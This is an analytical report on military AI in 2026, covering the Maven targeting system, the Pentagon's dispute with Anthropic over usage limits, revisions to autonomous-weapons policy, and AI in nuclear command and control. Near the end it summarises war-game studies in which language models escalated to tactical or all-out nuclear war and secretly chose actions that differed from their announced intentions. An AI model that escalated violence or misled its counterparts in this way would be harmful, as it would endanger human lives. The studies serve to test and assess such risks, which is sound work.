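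Ding discusses the USS Vincennes, the cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its large displays did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare altitude readings taken at different times. Some of them believed the airliner was diving towards the ship when it was climbing. This supports the view that the crew misread the system rather than distrusted it. Ding also discusses the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors, after its crew became confused about which console controlled the steering.

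If Ding is right, faster development can make software safer, provided that it brings users and engineers together. The 18th Airborne Corps has them work together, one of the practices CSET wants other units to copy. But frequent updates also make past use a less reliable guide, because even after a thousand good strikes with one version of a program, the next version may have new faults.

Independent testers could look for those faults, but the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut proposed funding for its operational testing office by two thirds, according to Liang.

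### Making Maven permanent

On 9 March 2026, nine days after the war with Iran began, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo that the Maven Smart System would become a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own line in the Pentagon's budget. CSIS reports that the memo also gave officials 30 days to move oversight of the system to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

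Permanent funding makes a tool harder to give up. Commands can plan their staffing around software they expect to keep, and after some years they may have too few people who can do the work without it. Liang describes a proposal by senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, that would make the Pentagon assess how AI affects "essential warfighter skills". The proposal is now in the Senate's draft defence bill.

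The Pentagon is also reorganising its people around autonomous weapons. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer and new career paths for troops who specialise in robotics. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by October 2027. The command needs legislation, but the memo says the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act. People who have built careers in the command will have reason to argue for its growth, whether or not the weapons perform well.

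The Pentagon made these commitments with limited ability to learn from experience. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its wider plan for linking sensors and weapons. Maven is now a core part of that plan. According to CSIS, the auditors also found limited awareness of the lessons from experiments.

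### The dispute over "any lawful use"

While Maven was becoming permanent, the Pentagon was trying to remove limits that Anthropic had set on the use of Claude, its AI model that ran on Maven. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's $200 million contract from July 2025 restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the company refused to drop those restrictions.

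On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar military contractors from working with it. Trump allowed six months for the transition, so American forces were still using Anthropic's model when the war began.

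According to SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*, Hegseth holds that the Pentagon should be free to use AI in any legal way it sees fit. He told SpaceX employees in January that he would reject models "that won't allow you to fight wars". A reasonable argument for this is that voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and that a supplier that objected mid-campaign could endanger troops. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, complained that the department had depended on a single AI vendor and could not easily switch to others on its classified networks.

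Anthropic says it is concerned about unchecked government use of AI, including fully autonomous armed drones and surveillance that could track dissent. Because the law sets no explicit limit on AI in the steps before a lethal decision, "any lawful use" leaves most of the limits to Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. The company sued, arguing that the government may not "punish a company for its protected speech", as quoted by CBS News. Its early results in court were mixed, according to CSIS.

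Google accepted a similar phrase with qualifications. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites press reports, the agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" but says Google's AI should not be used in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control. Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions. The Pentagon was therefore willing to sign a contract that called for human control, as long as the supplier could not enforce it by refusing a particular operation.

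The January order came seven weeks before the Iran war, so success in that war cannot explain it. Earlier success may have contributed indirectly. Claude had become useful enough for the Pentagon to depend on it, which made the supplier's conditions more of a problem.

### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 has been the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Breaking Defense reported that by 2019 no weapon had been required to go through the directive's senior review. Either no proposed weapon had needed the review or officials had waived it. The Pentagon has since become less forthcoming. It discloses little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

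The 2023 revision made the review procedure clearer but also widened the exemptions. The old version exempted automatic defences against sudden or massed attacks. The new one also exempts networked defences whose human supervisor is somewhere else. If the network fails, such a weapon may still fire with nobody able to watch or stop it. Another new exemption covers weapons that target equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, pointed out that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone.

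President Trump ordered the next revision in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards. Previously, the Pentagon only had to reissue, update or cancel such directives every ten years. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology. They also give officials a yearly chance to rewrite a rule that people have stopped following.

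NSPM-11 tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it does not order weaker human control. It also requires agencies to test AI systems and ensure that they are reliable and controllable, and it keeps commanders accountable. The revised directive could even cover more than the old one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that connects the steps of an attack as a weapon system in its own right. Depending on the wording, this could bring software like Maven under the directive for the first time.

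Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, objected mainly to the speed of the revision. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in countries that host them. The United States could lose its bases or overflight rights there after such an incident, so an enemy would have reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. His six questions included whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to civilian harm. He asked for answers by 26 June but had received none when he spoke to reporters the week after sending the letter.

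NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the directive, which defines autonomous weapons as ones that can engage targets without further human input. It also differs from the view of Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief. At a symposium his office organised, he asked whether every autonomous decision would always have a human in the loop and said, "I don't think that's possible anymore" (The Washington Times, 2024).

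The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Vincent's December account of the plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command does not mention a new directive. The Pentagon could have issued one quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex, so some of the new policy will stay secret.

Public knowledge of that targeting doctrine is limited too. Amoussou relies on a Bloomberg report, which is based on internal documents and comments from a representative of the Joint Chiefs and a Pentagon official. The doctrine is unpublished, though not necessarily classified. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell which steps the software may start by itself, or whether its supervisor must act before the next step begins.

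### What Congress might put into law

Pentagon directives are easy to change, so some members of Congress want the law to require human judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft would make the existing reviews of autonomous weapons a legal requirement and set up a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If people reported to it honestly, the database would supply some of the evidence missing from current campaigns.

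The Senate text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed (2026). The bill makes it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable under continuous and rigorous human oversight. It defines two "levels of human judgment" only by how dangerous a failure would be. For example, a weapon that poses moderate to high risk to human life is at level 2, but the definition does not specify what a person must do at that level.

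The Coons-Reed bill would let the defence secretary exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors from the bill's general oversight rules, if a review found it safer and more reliable than alternatives with continuous human supervision. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. A separate ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply. This procedure is better than letting supervision lapse through habit, because it requires a comparison and gives people outside the Pentagon a veto. But it depends on the comparison being honest and made under conditions like those in which the weapon will operate.

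Other provisions would let the Pentagon keep relying on old evidence. Each approval would last three years and would extend to any "substantially similar variant" of the weapon. The Pentagon could also waive an updated legal review for more than a year if it deployed a system in response to a conflict, which is when new software is most likely to meet unfamiliar conditions.

The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Both chambers would have to agree on a text before any of this became law. The Washington Sun reported in early December that Congress was still weighing additions to the annual defence bill, so the autonomous-weapons provisions were still unsettled.

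### Did battlefield success cause these changes?

Only some of the public justifications refer to results in war. Hegseth came closest when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which he presented as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). But he said that Ukraine's lesson was "not that one type of drone wins wars". He concluded instead that armed forces need to adapt quickly, which is a reason to buy and modify drones faster but not necessarily to let them choose targets.

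Feinberg's reasons for making Maven permanent were more administrative. He wanted to preserve an advantage in making decisions from data, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes his promise of "stable funding and resourcing". Maven's contract ceiling had already passed $1 billion in May 2025, and the wider plan to link sensors and weapons dates from 2019. The first ten days of the war may have helped Maven's supporters win an argument about funding, but the Pentagon seems unlikely to have planned the whole change in that time.

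NSPM-11 cites "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations, dependence on single vendors, and competitors' use of autonomous technology, but does not mention Iran. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), refers to "surging demand" for AI. Some of that demand may come from commanders impressed by Maven, but some must come from officials following orders to adopt AI.

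Those orders came before the war. The Nation (2026) describes a memo of 9 January in which Hegseth directed the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" institution, and a strategy to speed up adoption that followed three days later. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counts at least $75 billion for AI-driven programmes since 2016, and the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons and related systems for 2026 alone. The center attributes some of the pressure to drone warfare in Ukraine. Success there could have influenced American policy even if success in Iran came too late to start it.

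American policy seems not to have been very sensitive to battlefield results, good or bad. If results in Iran had been driving policy, the Minab strike should have slowed it, but NSPM-11 followed a little over three months later, and Hegseth announced the new command in the same month that Bloomberg reported the findings on overreliance on AI. This evidence is imperfect, because officials at first blamed human error and may not have counted Minab as a failure of AI.

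On this evidence, success in Iran probably sped up some changes and made them easier to defend, but did not start them. Officials' stated reasons may overstate or understate its influence, because they may cite a victory to justify what they already wanted, or leave it out because "lessons from several operations" sounds more considered. Drafts of the targeting doctrine from before and after 28 February would be much better evidence.

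### What slows the process

Military lawyers can stop a strike, and Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* cites their reviews as one reason to doubt that targeting has become autonomous. But lawyers depend on the facts analysts supply. If the file on the Minab school described it as part of a naval base, a lawyer who accepted that description would have had little reason to object to targeting it. Lawyers also cannot set the pace of a campaign. Gary Corn, a lawyer who used to advise the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that the question was how fast to "run with scissors", and that the present approach was to sprint.

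Liability gives commanders a personal reason to be careful. The Pentagon holds that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of AI tools. This responsibility would restrain delegation more if it also reached the people who set staffing levels and target quotas. An officer who insists on checking every target causes a delay that superiors notice at once, while a wrong strike may not come to light for months, if ever.

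Some senior officers are openly cautious. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads U.S. Special Operations Command, told a conference in 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force. He could imagine AI determining what to hit, but only if people were confident that it would direct violence "only where we intend it". A long run of apparent successes could persuade him, or his successor, that AI has met this condition.

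Other officers in his command mostly described AI as a way to save time on routine work. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force special operations, said that during the Iran war his troops used software "bots" to lower the classification of top secret intelligence within seconds so they could share it with drone operators. Such work can build confidence in AI even though no machine is choosing a target.

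Helen Toner, who leads CSET, thinks the public underestimates the military's caution, because commanders want to hit the enemy without killing civilians or their own troops. But such caution does not always mean opposition to AI in targeting. Joseph Votel, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to help select targets because it can go through far more data than people can.

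Public reaction to mistakes has led to scrutiny but, so far, few limits. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested against military AI, but Palantir soon took its place, and by 2026 Google was again supplying AI to the Pentagon.

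## How delegation could reach nuclear weapons

Nuclear forces follow stricter rules than conventional targeting cells. Since the 1950s, officials have added locks, codes and procedures to prevent a mistaken launch. These precautions make it harder for delegation to spread from conventional to nuclear weapons, but don't rule it out, because a computer can influence a nuclear decision without any authority to launch.

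### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when an authorized leader orders their use, and they must never go off otherwise. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the U.S. National Security Council under President Biden, describes both aims in *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview. Spare radio links to missile crews help ensure that an order gets through. Coded locks and the rule that two officers must act together help keep the weapons from going off without one.

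The aims of carrying out valid launch orders and blocking false ones conflict. Suppose, with invented figures, that each officer refuses 5 per cent of valid orders and obeys 1 per cent of false ones. Requiring two officers who judge independently, instead of one, raises the share of valid orders that fail from 5 per cent to almost 10 per cent, but cuts the share of false orders that succeed from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

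Automation mostly helps with "always", the requirement that nuclear weapons launch whenever a valid order is given. A machine doesn't refuse an order, and it can act after an attack has killed the people who would have given one. For the same reasons, it may carry out a false order that an officer would have questioned. Herbert Lin notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that no known system has a literal button that fires the missiles. The leader's order goes down a chain of people, who are supposed to pass on valid orders and block unauthorised ones.

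### The minutes available

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive in less than half that time. Satellites detect the hot exhaust soon after launch, but ground radars pick up the warheads only later. Under a policy called launch on warning, a leader would fire land-based missiles before the enemy could destroy them, and so has to decide in the time that remains. The real times are partly secret and depend on the attack, so the table uses illustrative round figures.

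| Minutes | Missile from another continent | Missile from a nearby submarine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight time | 30 | 12 |
| Detection and confirmation by radar | 12 | 4 |
| Assessing the data and reaching the leader | 3 | 3 |
| Sending the order and launching | 5 | 5 |
| Left for the decision | 10 | 0 |

Software that cut the assessment from three minutes to one would give the leader 12 minutes instead of 10 in the first case, and two instead of none in the second. Vaddi thinks even a few minutes matter a lot. But a military that trusted its software might also stop waiting for the radars. The leader would then have more time to decide, but the alarm would be less reliable.

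How long a leader has to decide also depends on which weapons the state owns. As Lin notes, a state without vulnerable missiles in silos would not have to launch on warning. A leader who is confident that the state's submarines will survive can wait to see whether anything explodes. If the attack were real, the result would be terrible, but launching would not stop the incoming missiles.

### From warning to the launch order

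In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes existing warning systems as semi-automated in detecting and tracking possible launches, and thinks AI could improve how information is processed, verified and presented. Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on Russian nuclear arms who joined Vaddi in the interview, wants AI throughout the command system, provided that the president alone decides on nuclear use.

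Software that combines data from many sensors is useful when the sensors disagree, but it may be fooled when they all receive the same false data. In November 1979, a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer, which then reported a Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI integrating all the warning data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, because a realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would show in a real attack. This argument holds for software that receives only the false data, but it may be too strong for software with its own link to the radar and satellite sites. Officers resolved the alarm by checking with those sites, which had detected no missiles, and such software could have made the same check.

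The next task is to assess what a detection means. An enemy that sends its submarines to sea may be preparing to attack, or may fear that it is about to be attacked. Lin thinks AI is poorly suited to judging intent, because people often can't check its answer against a known truth. Engineers also can't train it on data from a nuclear war between great powers, because there has never been one.

AI could then advise on a response. Vaddi imagines software that shows a president which targets no longer matter or have already been destroyed by other weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* points out that a president may want to spare some targets and add others, but has only a few minutes to ask for changes. A decision-support tool could estimate the military effects and civilian deaths of each new option much faster than staff can.

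A leader can also give subordinates authority in advance. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower allowed some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. Vaddi describes how machines might one day receive similar authority. In this scenario, a president approves a general plan to destroy China's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then attack their targets without further approval. No American nuclear weapon works this way, and Vaddi is describing a period perhaps thirty years from now.

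McGuire would be comfortable with a firm rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. He notes that American officials already worry about accidents with Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater nuclear weapon. But he expects that once a nuclear war had begun, people would delegate many later decisions to AI, possibly including some about nuclear use. A rule that covers only the first launch would not prevent such delegation.

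### What Perimeter automated

No other state is known to have gone as far as the Soviet Union in delegating nuclear decisions. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so they deployed Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that the system would monitor Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the top leadership, automatically transfer launch authority to a lower-level official operating it.

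Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority and the judgment that an attack had happened and the leaders were out of reach, but a person still had to launch. According to the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders first had to activate the system in a crisis, and the officers in its bunker would fire special rockets to broadcast launch orders to the missile force. Soviet designers also considered a version without officers, but by his account they did not build it.

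It's less clear how much those officers would have decided. They would have been deep underground, cut off from their leaders, with instruments indicating that their country was under nuclear attack. If they had trained to launch whenever the conditions were met, they would have resembled the person in Article 36's example who presses a button every time a light comes on. But people can refuse to do in a real crisis what they did in training, and these officers were never tested in one.

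The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. There is no reliable public account of how Russia has since changed the system's sensors and software, or whether it has kept a person at the last step before launch.

McGuire, unlike Schwartz and Horowitz, thinks Soviet leaders automated because they did not trust their people to use the weapons. This fits only partly, since Perimeter would have given launch authority to fairly junior officers, but it makes sense if leaders wanted to avoid giving that authority to many commanders in peacetime. On either explanation, they automated because they feared losing control of their forces, and they did not need to see automation succeed in battle first.

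### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983 when the computer reported one American missile launch and then four more. He judged the alarm false and did not warn his superiors of an attack. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket exhaust. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people who want a human in the loop for nuclear decisions presumably have someone like Petrov in mind.

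Petrov later explained that he doubted the warning because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and because the ground radars showed nothing. Both reasons came from outside the satellite system. He also distrusted the system because it was new. Ten years without a false alarm would have given him more reason to believe it, which might have made a disaster more likely, since the system could still have misread sunlight at that angle.

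Petrov probably gets slightly too much credit in the usual lesson, described by the Irregular Warfare Center, that only human judgment separated a computer error from a nuclear exchange. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, though they would have had less time to think. We also can't tell from one case how often officers recognise a false alarm. Vaddi says nuclear states have since tried to ensure that no single person is in Petrov's position.

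### How a leader could have the final word but not the choice

Petrov could compare the alarm with other information that a leader at the end of an automated process might not have. Lin imagines a fully automated system that takes in data from satellites and radars and gives the national leader a confident recommendation. A human is formally in the loop because the leader can refuse, but the leader knows only what the software has reported about the attack.

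Suppose software reports 200 incoming missiles with 98 per cent confidence and shows the president three ways to retaliate, next to a countdown. The software has already determined which signals count as missiles. It doesn't list waiting as an option because its designers asked only for ways to retaliate. The countdown is based on the assumption that the land-based missiles must be launched before the attack arrives. To refuse to retaliate, the president would have to reject the warning, the options and the deadline within minutes, without any contrary evidence. Automation bias would make that harder, and the 98 per cent figure could be badly wrong for an event as rare as a nuclear attack.

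Human advisers also filter information, and a general can leave out the option to wait as easily as an AI system can. But a president can ask the general what the radar crews said, notice hesitation, or listen to a second adviser who disagrees. Designers could preserve some of these checks by showing the sensor reports separately, always including the option to wait, and adding a second assessment based on different data.

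The human in the loop used to do more than decide whether to launch. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* explains that this person also verified and analysed information from the command systems and dealt with technical faults. A state that automated the checking could still truthfully say that a human was in the loop, although that person would do much less than before.

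Keating sees the limits of human approval in a CNN report from September 2026 about false AI intelligence during the war with Iran.

### Conventional targeting as a nuclear threat

AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war without being part of any nuclear command system. A state relies on hidden submarines and mobile launchers to retaliate after a first strike. If a rival's conventional targeting software can find them, the state may fear losing them and feel pressure to use them early.

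Small improvements in searching for mobile launchers can matter a great deal. Suppose a state has 20 of them, and an attacker has the same, independent chance of finding and destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 20 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | About 1 in a million |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

In practice, the odds of hitting each launcher are linked, since one good decoy or one bad satellite image can affect many of them. An attacker also needs to be very confident of destroying every launcher, because one that survives could destroy a city. But the defender has to plan for what the attacker might be able to do, and may judge this from the attacker's performance in other wars. A thousand targets hit in one day in Iran would alarm a government with 20 launchers, even if most of those targets were fixed buildings that planners had listed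 long before.

Vaddi sees a possible benefit. If a conventional drone can destroy a mobile launcher in a forest, the United States doesn't need to reserve two or three nuclear weapons for it, and might eventually manage with a smaller arsenal. But the launcher's owner would see the same drone as part of a disarming attack.

Vaddi and McGuire disagree about how soon submarines could become too easy to detect. McGuire thinks detection is improving so fast that nobody can count on a vessel hundreds of feet long staying hidden, even over the next five to ten years. Vaddi doubts that submarines will become so exposed that soon, and he expects navies to use AI to hide them as well as to find them. Still, he thinks that even a 10 per cent increase in the risk to American submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

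Delegating attacks on satellites is another risk. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If the enemy's nuclear forces also rely on those satellites, the enemy may take the attack as the start of a nuclear war. A commander could delegate that authority after a string of conventional successes without ever thinking of it as a nuclear decision.

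### Language models in simulated crises

Language models could one day help staff draft options for a leader, and researchers have tested how they behave in imaginary conflicts. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations with eight fictional nations. In each run, one model controlled all eight. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

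GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never took a nuclear action. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions, but a single simulation could include hundreds of actions. In the scenario that began without any conflict, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation. A version of GPT-4 without safety training averaged about 20, and once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, found no significant de-escalation over time in any model, though most of the increases in escalation from start to finish weren't significant either.

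In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each pair met six times, and each model played itself once. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 actions to choose from, described in words, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The more aggressive side usually gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that escalated the action by one to three steps.

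The table shows how often each model reached four levels. Each has 14 appearances, because a game against itself counts twice.

| Level reached, or a higher one | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear strike | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strikes on cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

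Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. Press accounts often confuse use with threats, and the paper's own scale makes this easy. The count includes every action at or above a tactical strike on the scale, but two of the higher actions are only threats to strike cities. A model that went straight from conventional fighting to such a threat would count as having used nuclear weapons. Payne notes that threats of this kind came before any nuclear use only three times, so tactical weapons were probably still used in at least 17 of the 21 games.

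All-out war happened three times, and Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned that choice into all-out war.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. It reached the tactical level in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. Its opponents had come to predict restraint. Gemini, for example, cited GPT-5.2's habit of backing away from its own threats just before GPT-5.2 escalated and won.

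The deadline may not have caused the change, however, because the games with deadlines also had more frightening briefings. One told the models that survival required "decisive nuclear action", and another that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the story. The rules also awarded territory for escalation, which may partly explain why no model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

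Neither study included human players. Payne cites work by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Rivera and colleagues cite older research in which heavily computerised war games were more likely to end in nuclear use, perhaps because abstraction made the decision feel less serious.

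Such games can show that a model's choices depend on how people describe the situation. An officer who briefs an AI adviser could therefore change its advice without meaning to. The games can't show how likely a real command system is to start a nuclear war. The models played leaders, while a real system would more plausibly prepare options for staff, who have other information and must follow procedures. The samples are also small. Claude never reached all-out war in 14 appearances, but that record would be compatible with a true rate of up to 19 per cent, even if the appearances were independent. Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and expected newer versions to replace the tested models soon.

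### The case for some AI

Lin thinks the debate concentrates too much on the dangers. Most serious proposals fall somewhere between word-processing software that completes a typist's sentence, which nobody objects to, and a chatbot with launch codes, which nobody seriously proposes. They include predicting which missile parts will fail and planning a cruise missile's route before a war. AI could even help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon continuously evaluates people who work with these weapons for problems such as debt, drug use and security violations, and software could flag cases for a person to review. It could also verify the identity of people requesting access from the way they walk.

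Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky: mistakes have small consequences, civilian industry already has experience with something similar, people have time to review the output, there is a clear right answer, the rest of the system works without the AI, and someone can limit the damage if it fails. The table rates five possible uses on three of these conditions. The ratings are rough, and Lin does not score the uses this way.

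| Use | Time to review | Clear right answer | Damage can be limited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting which parts will fail | Days or more | Yes | Usually |
| Planning missile routes in peacetime | Days or more | Mostly | Yes, before a launch |
| Combining warning data | Minutes | Yes, but perhaps too late | If nobody acts on an error |
| Recommending a response to an attack | Minutes | No | Only if the leader refuses |
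| Retaliating automatically | None | Only on whether an attack occurred | Hardly |

Early warning of nuclear attack is the hardest case to judge, because software could cause false alarms or catch ones that people miss. If it did catch them, refusing to use it would also be dangerous. This is a reason to give software more freedom to question an alarm than to raise one. But that rule would be risky too, because a real attack might look like a false alarm at first.

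A serious argument for automatic retaliation is that it could also reduce the pressure to launch early. A leader who fears losing the ability to retaliate has a reason to launch at the first warning, and would have less reason to hurry if retaliation were certain even after the leader's death. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who want the United States to build its own dead hand for deterrence. McGuire thinks the United States would gain little, because its crews train to carry out a president's order and it has already planned for an attack that kills its leaders. A small nuclear state with few launchers would gain more. But it would probably also have fewer sensors to confirm an attack, so the states with the most to gain may be the least able to automate retaliation safely. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend making nuclear forces harder to destroy instead.

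The same certainty could help an aggressor. Schwartz and Horowitz asked more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. The public was over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat when a computer would launch the strike automatically. The legislators were nine points more likely to support backing down, but on average did not find the automated threat more believable. Their results are weak evidence, because with about 50 legislators in each group, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The public's response is better evidence that automated threats could work, at least in a hypothetical crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz still expect most leaders to reject automatic launch because of the risks.

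### Has success in war changed nuclear practice?

The best available evidence suggests that trust in AI has not spread from conventional to nuclear decisions, at least in the United States. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June, almost four months after the war with Iran began, that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued in some areas, such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, other operations and office work. If trust were spreading quickly, the first signs should have appeared around then.

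Some people with experience of military AI distinguish nuclear from conventional uses. Shanahan, who once led the Pentagon's AI program Project Maven, wants only human leaders to make nuclear launch decisions (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). Vaddi told ChinaTalk that during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons, a Pentagon spokesperson denied any plan to let AI decide to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon was trying to loosen limits on conventional military AI at the time, but its stated position on nuclear use did not loosen to match.

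Where AI does enter nuclear systems, modernisation is another explanation. The United States is replacing ageing command equipment, and both Agahi and the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) discuss AI as part of that work. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes how the United States, China and Russia are upgrading their arsenals to fill what they see as gaps in deterrence. These programmes would create opportunities to adopt AI even if it had failed in Iran.

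This evidence is limited because four months is short compared with the years nuclear programmes take, and the most important changes would be secret. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) finds that the United States and China both disclose little about AI's role in nuclear command. Lin says that no state's specific use of AI for this purpose is publicly known. The Irregular Warfare Center nevertheless claims that all nine nuclear states are building and deploying systems that shorten the time between detection and decision. This may be true of some, but public evidence cannot support it for all nine.

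Nuclear practice may also change first in a country other than the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz think that a government facing rapid conventional defeat would be more tempted to automate its nuclear forces, because it might lose its leaders before they could respond. American success with AI in Iran could therefore give a weaker nuclear state a reason to delegate, even if American nuclear practice stays the same.

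## Why rivals delegate, and whether they can check each other

A government may delegate decisions to machines it doesn't much trust because it fears a rival already has. The rival may have the same fear, so both might delegate even if both would prefer to keep people in charge.

### Speed as a motive

The physicist Altmann (2024) writes in *Verification Is Possible* that reaction time is probably the strongest military motive for autonomous weapons. A remotely controlled weapon sends video to an operator and waits for a reply, which takes seconds or even minutes. An autonomous weapon can react in a fraction of a second. Against an equal opponent, the slower side may lose its target, or its own weapons, before it can fire.

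Altmann adds that these delays don't matter when one side is far stronger. The American campaign in Iran is therefore poor evidence of how much speed would help against China. Faster decisions also help only when the decision is the slow part of an attack. Cutting approval from 30 minutes to one minute gains little if the aircraft needs two hours to reach the target.

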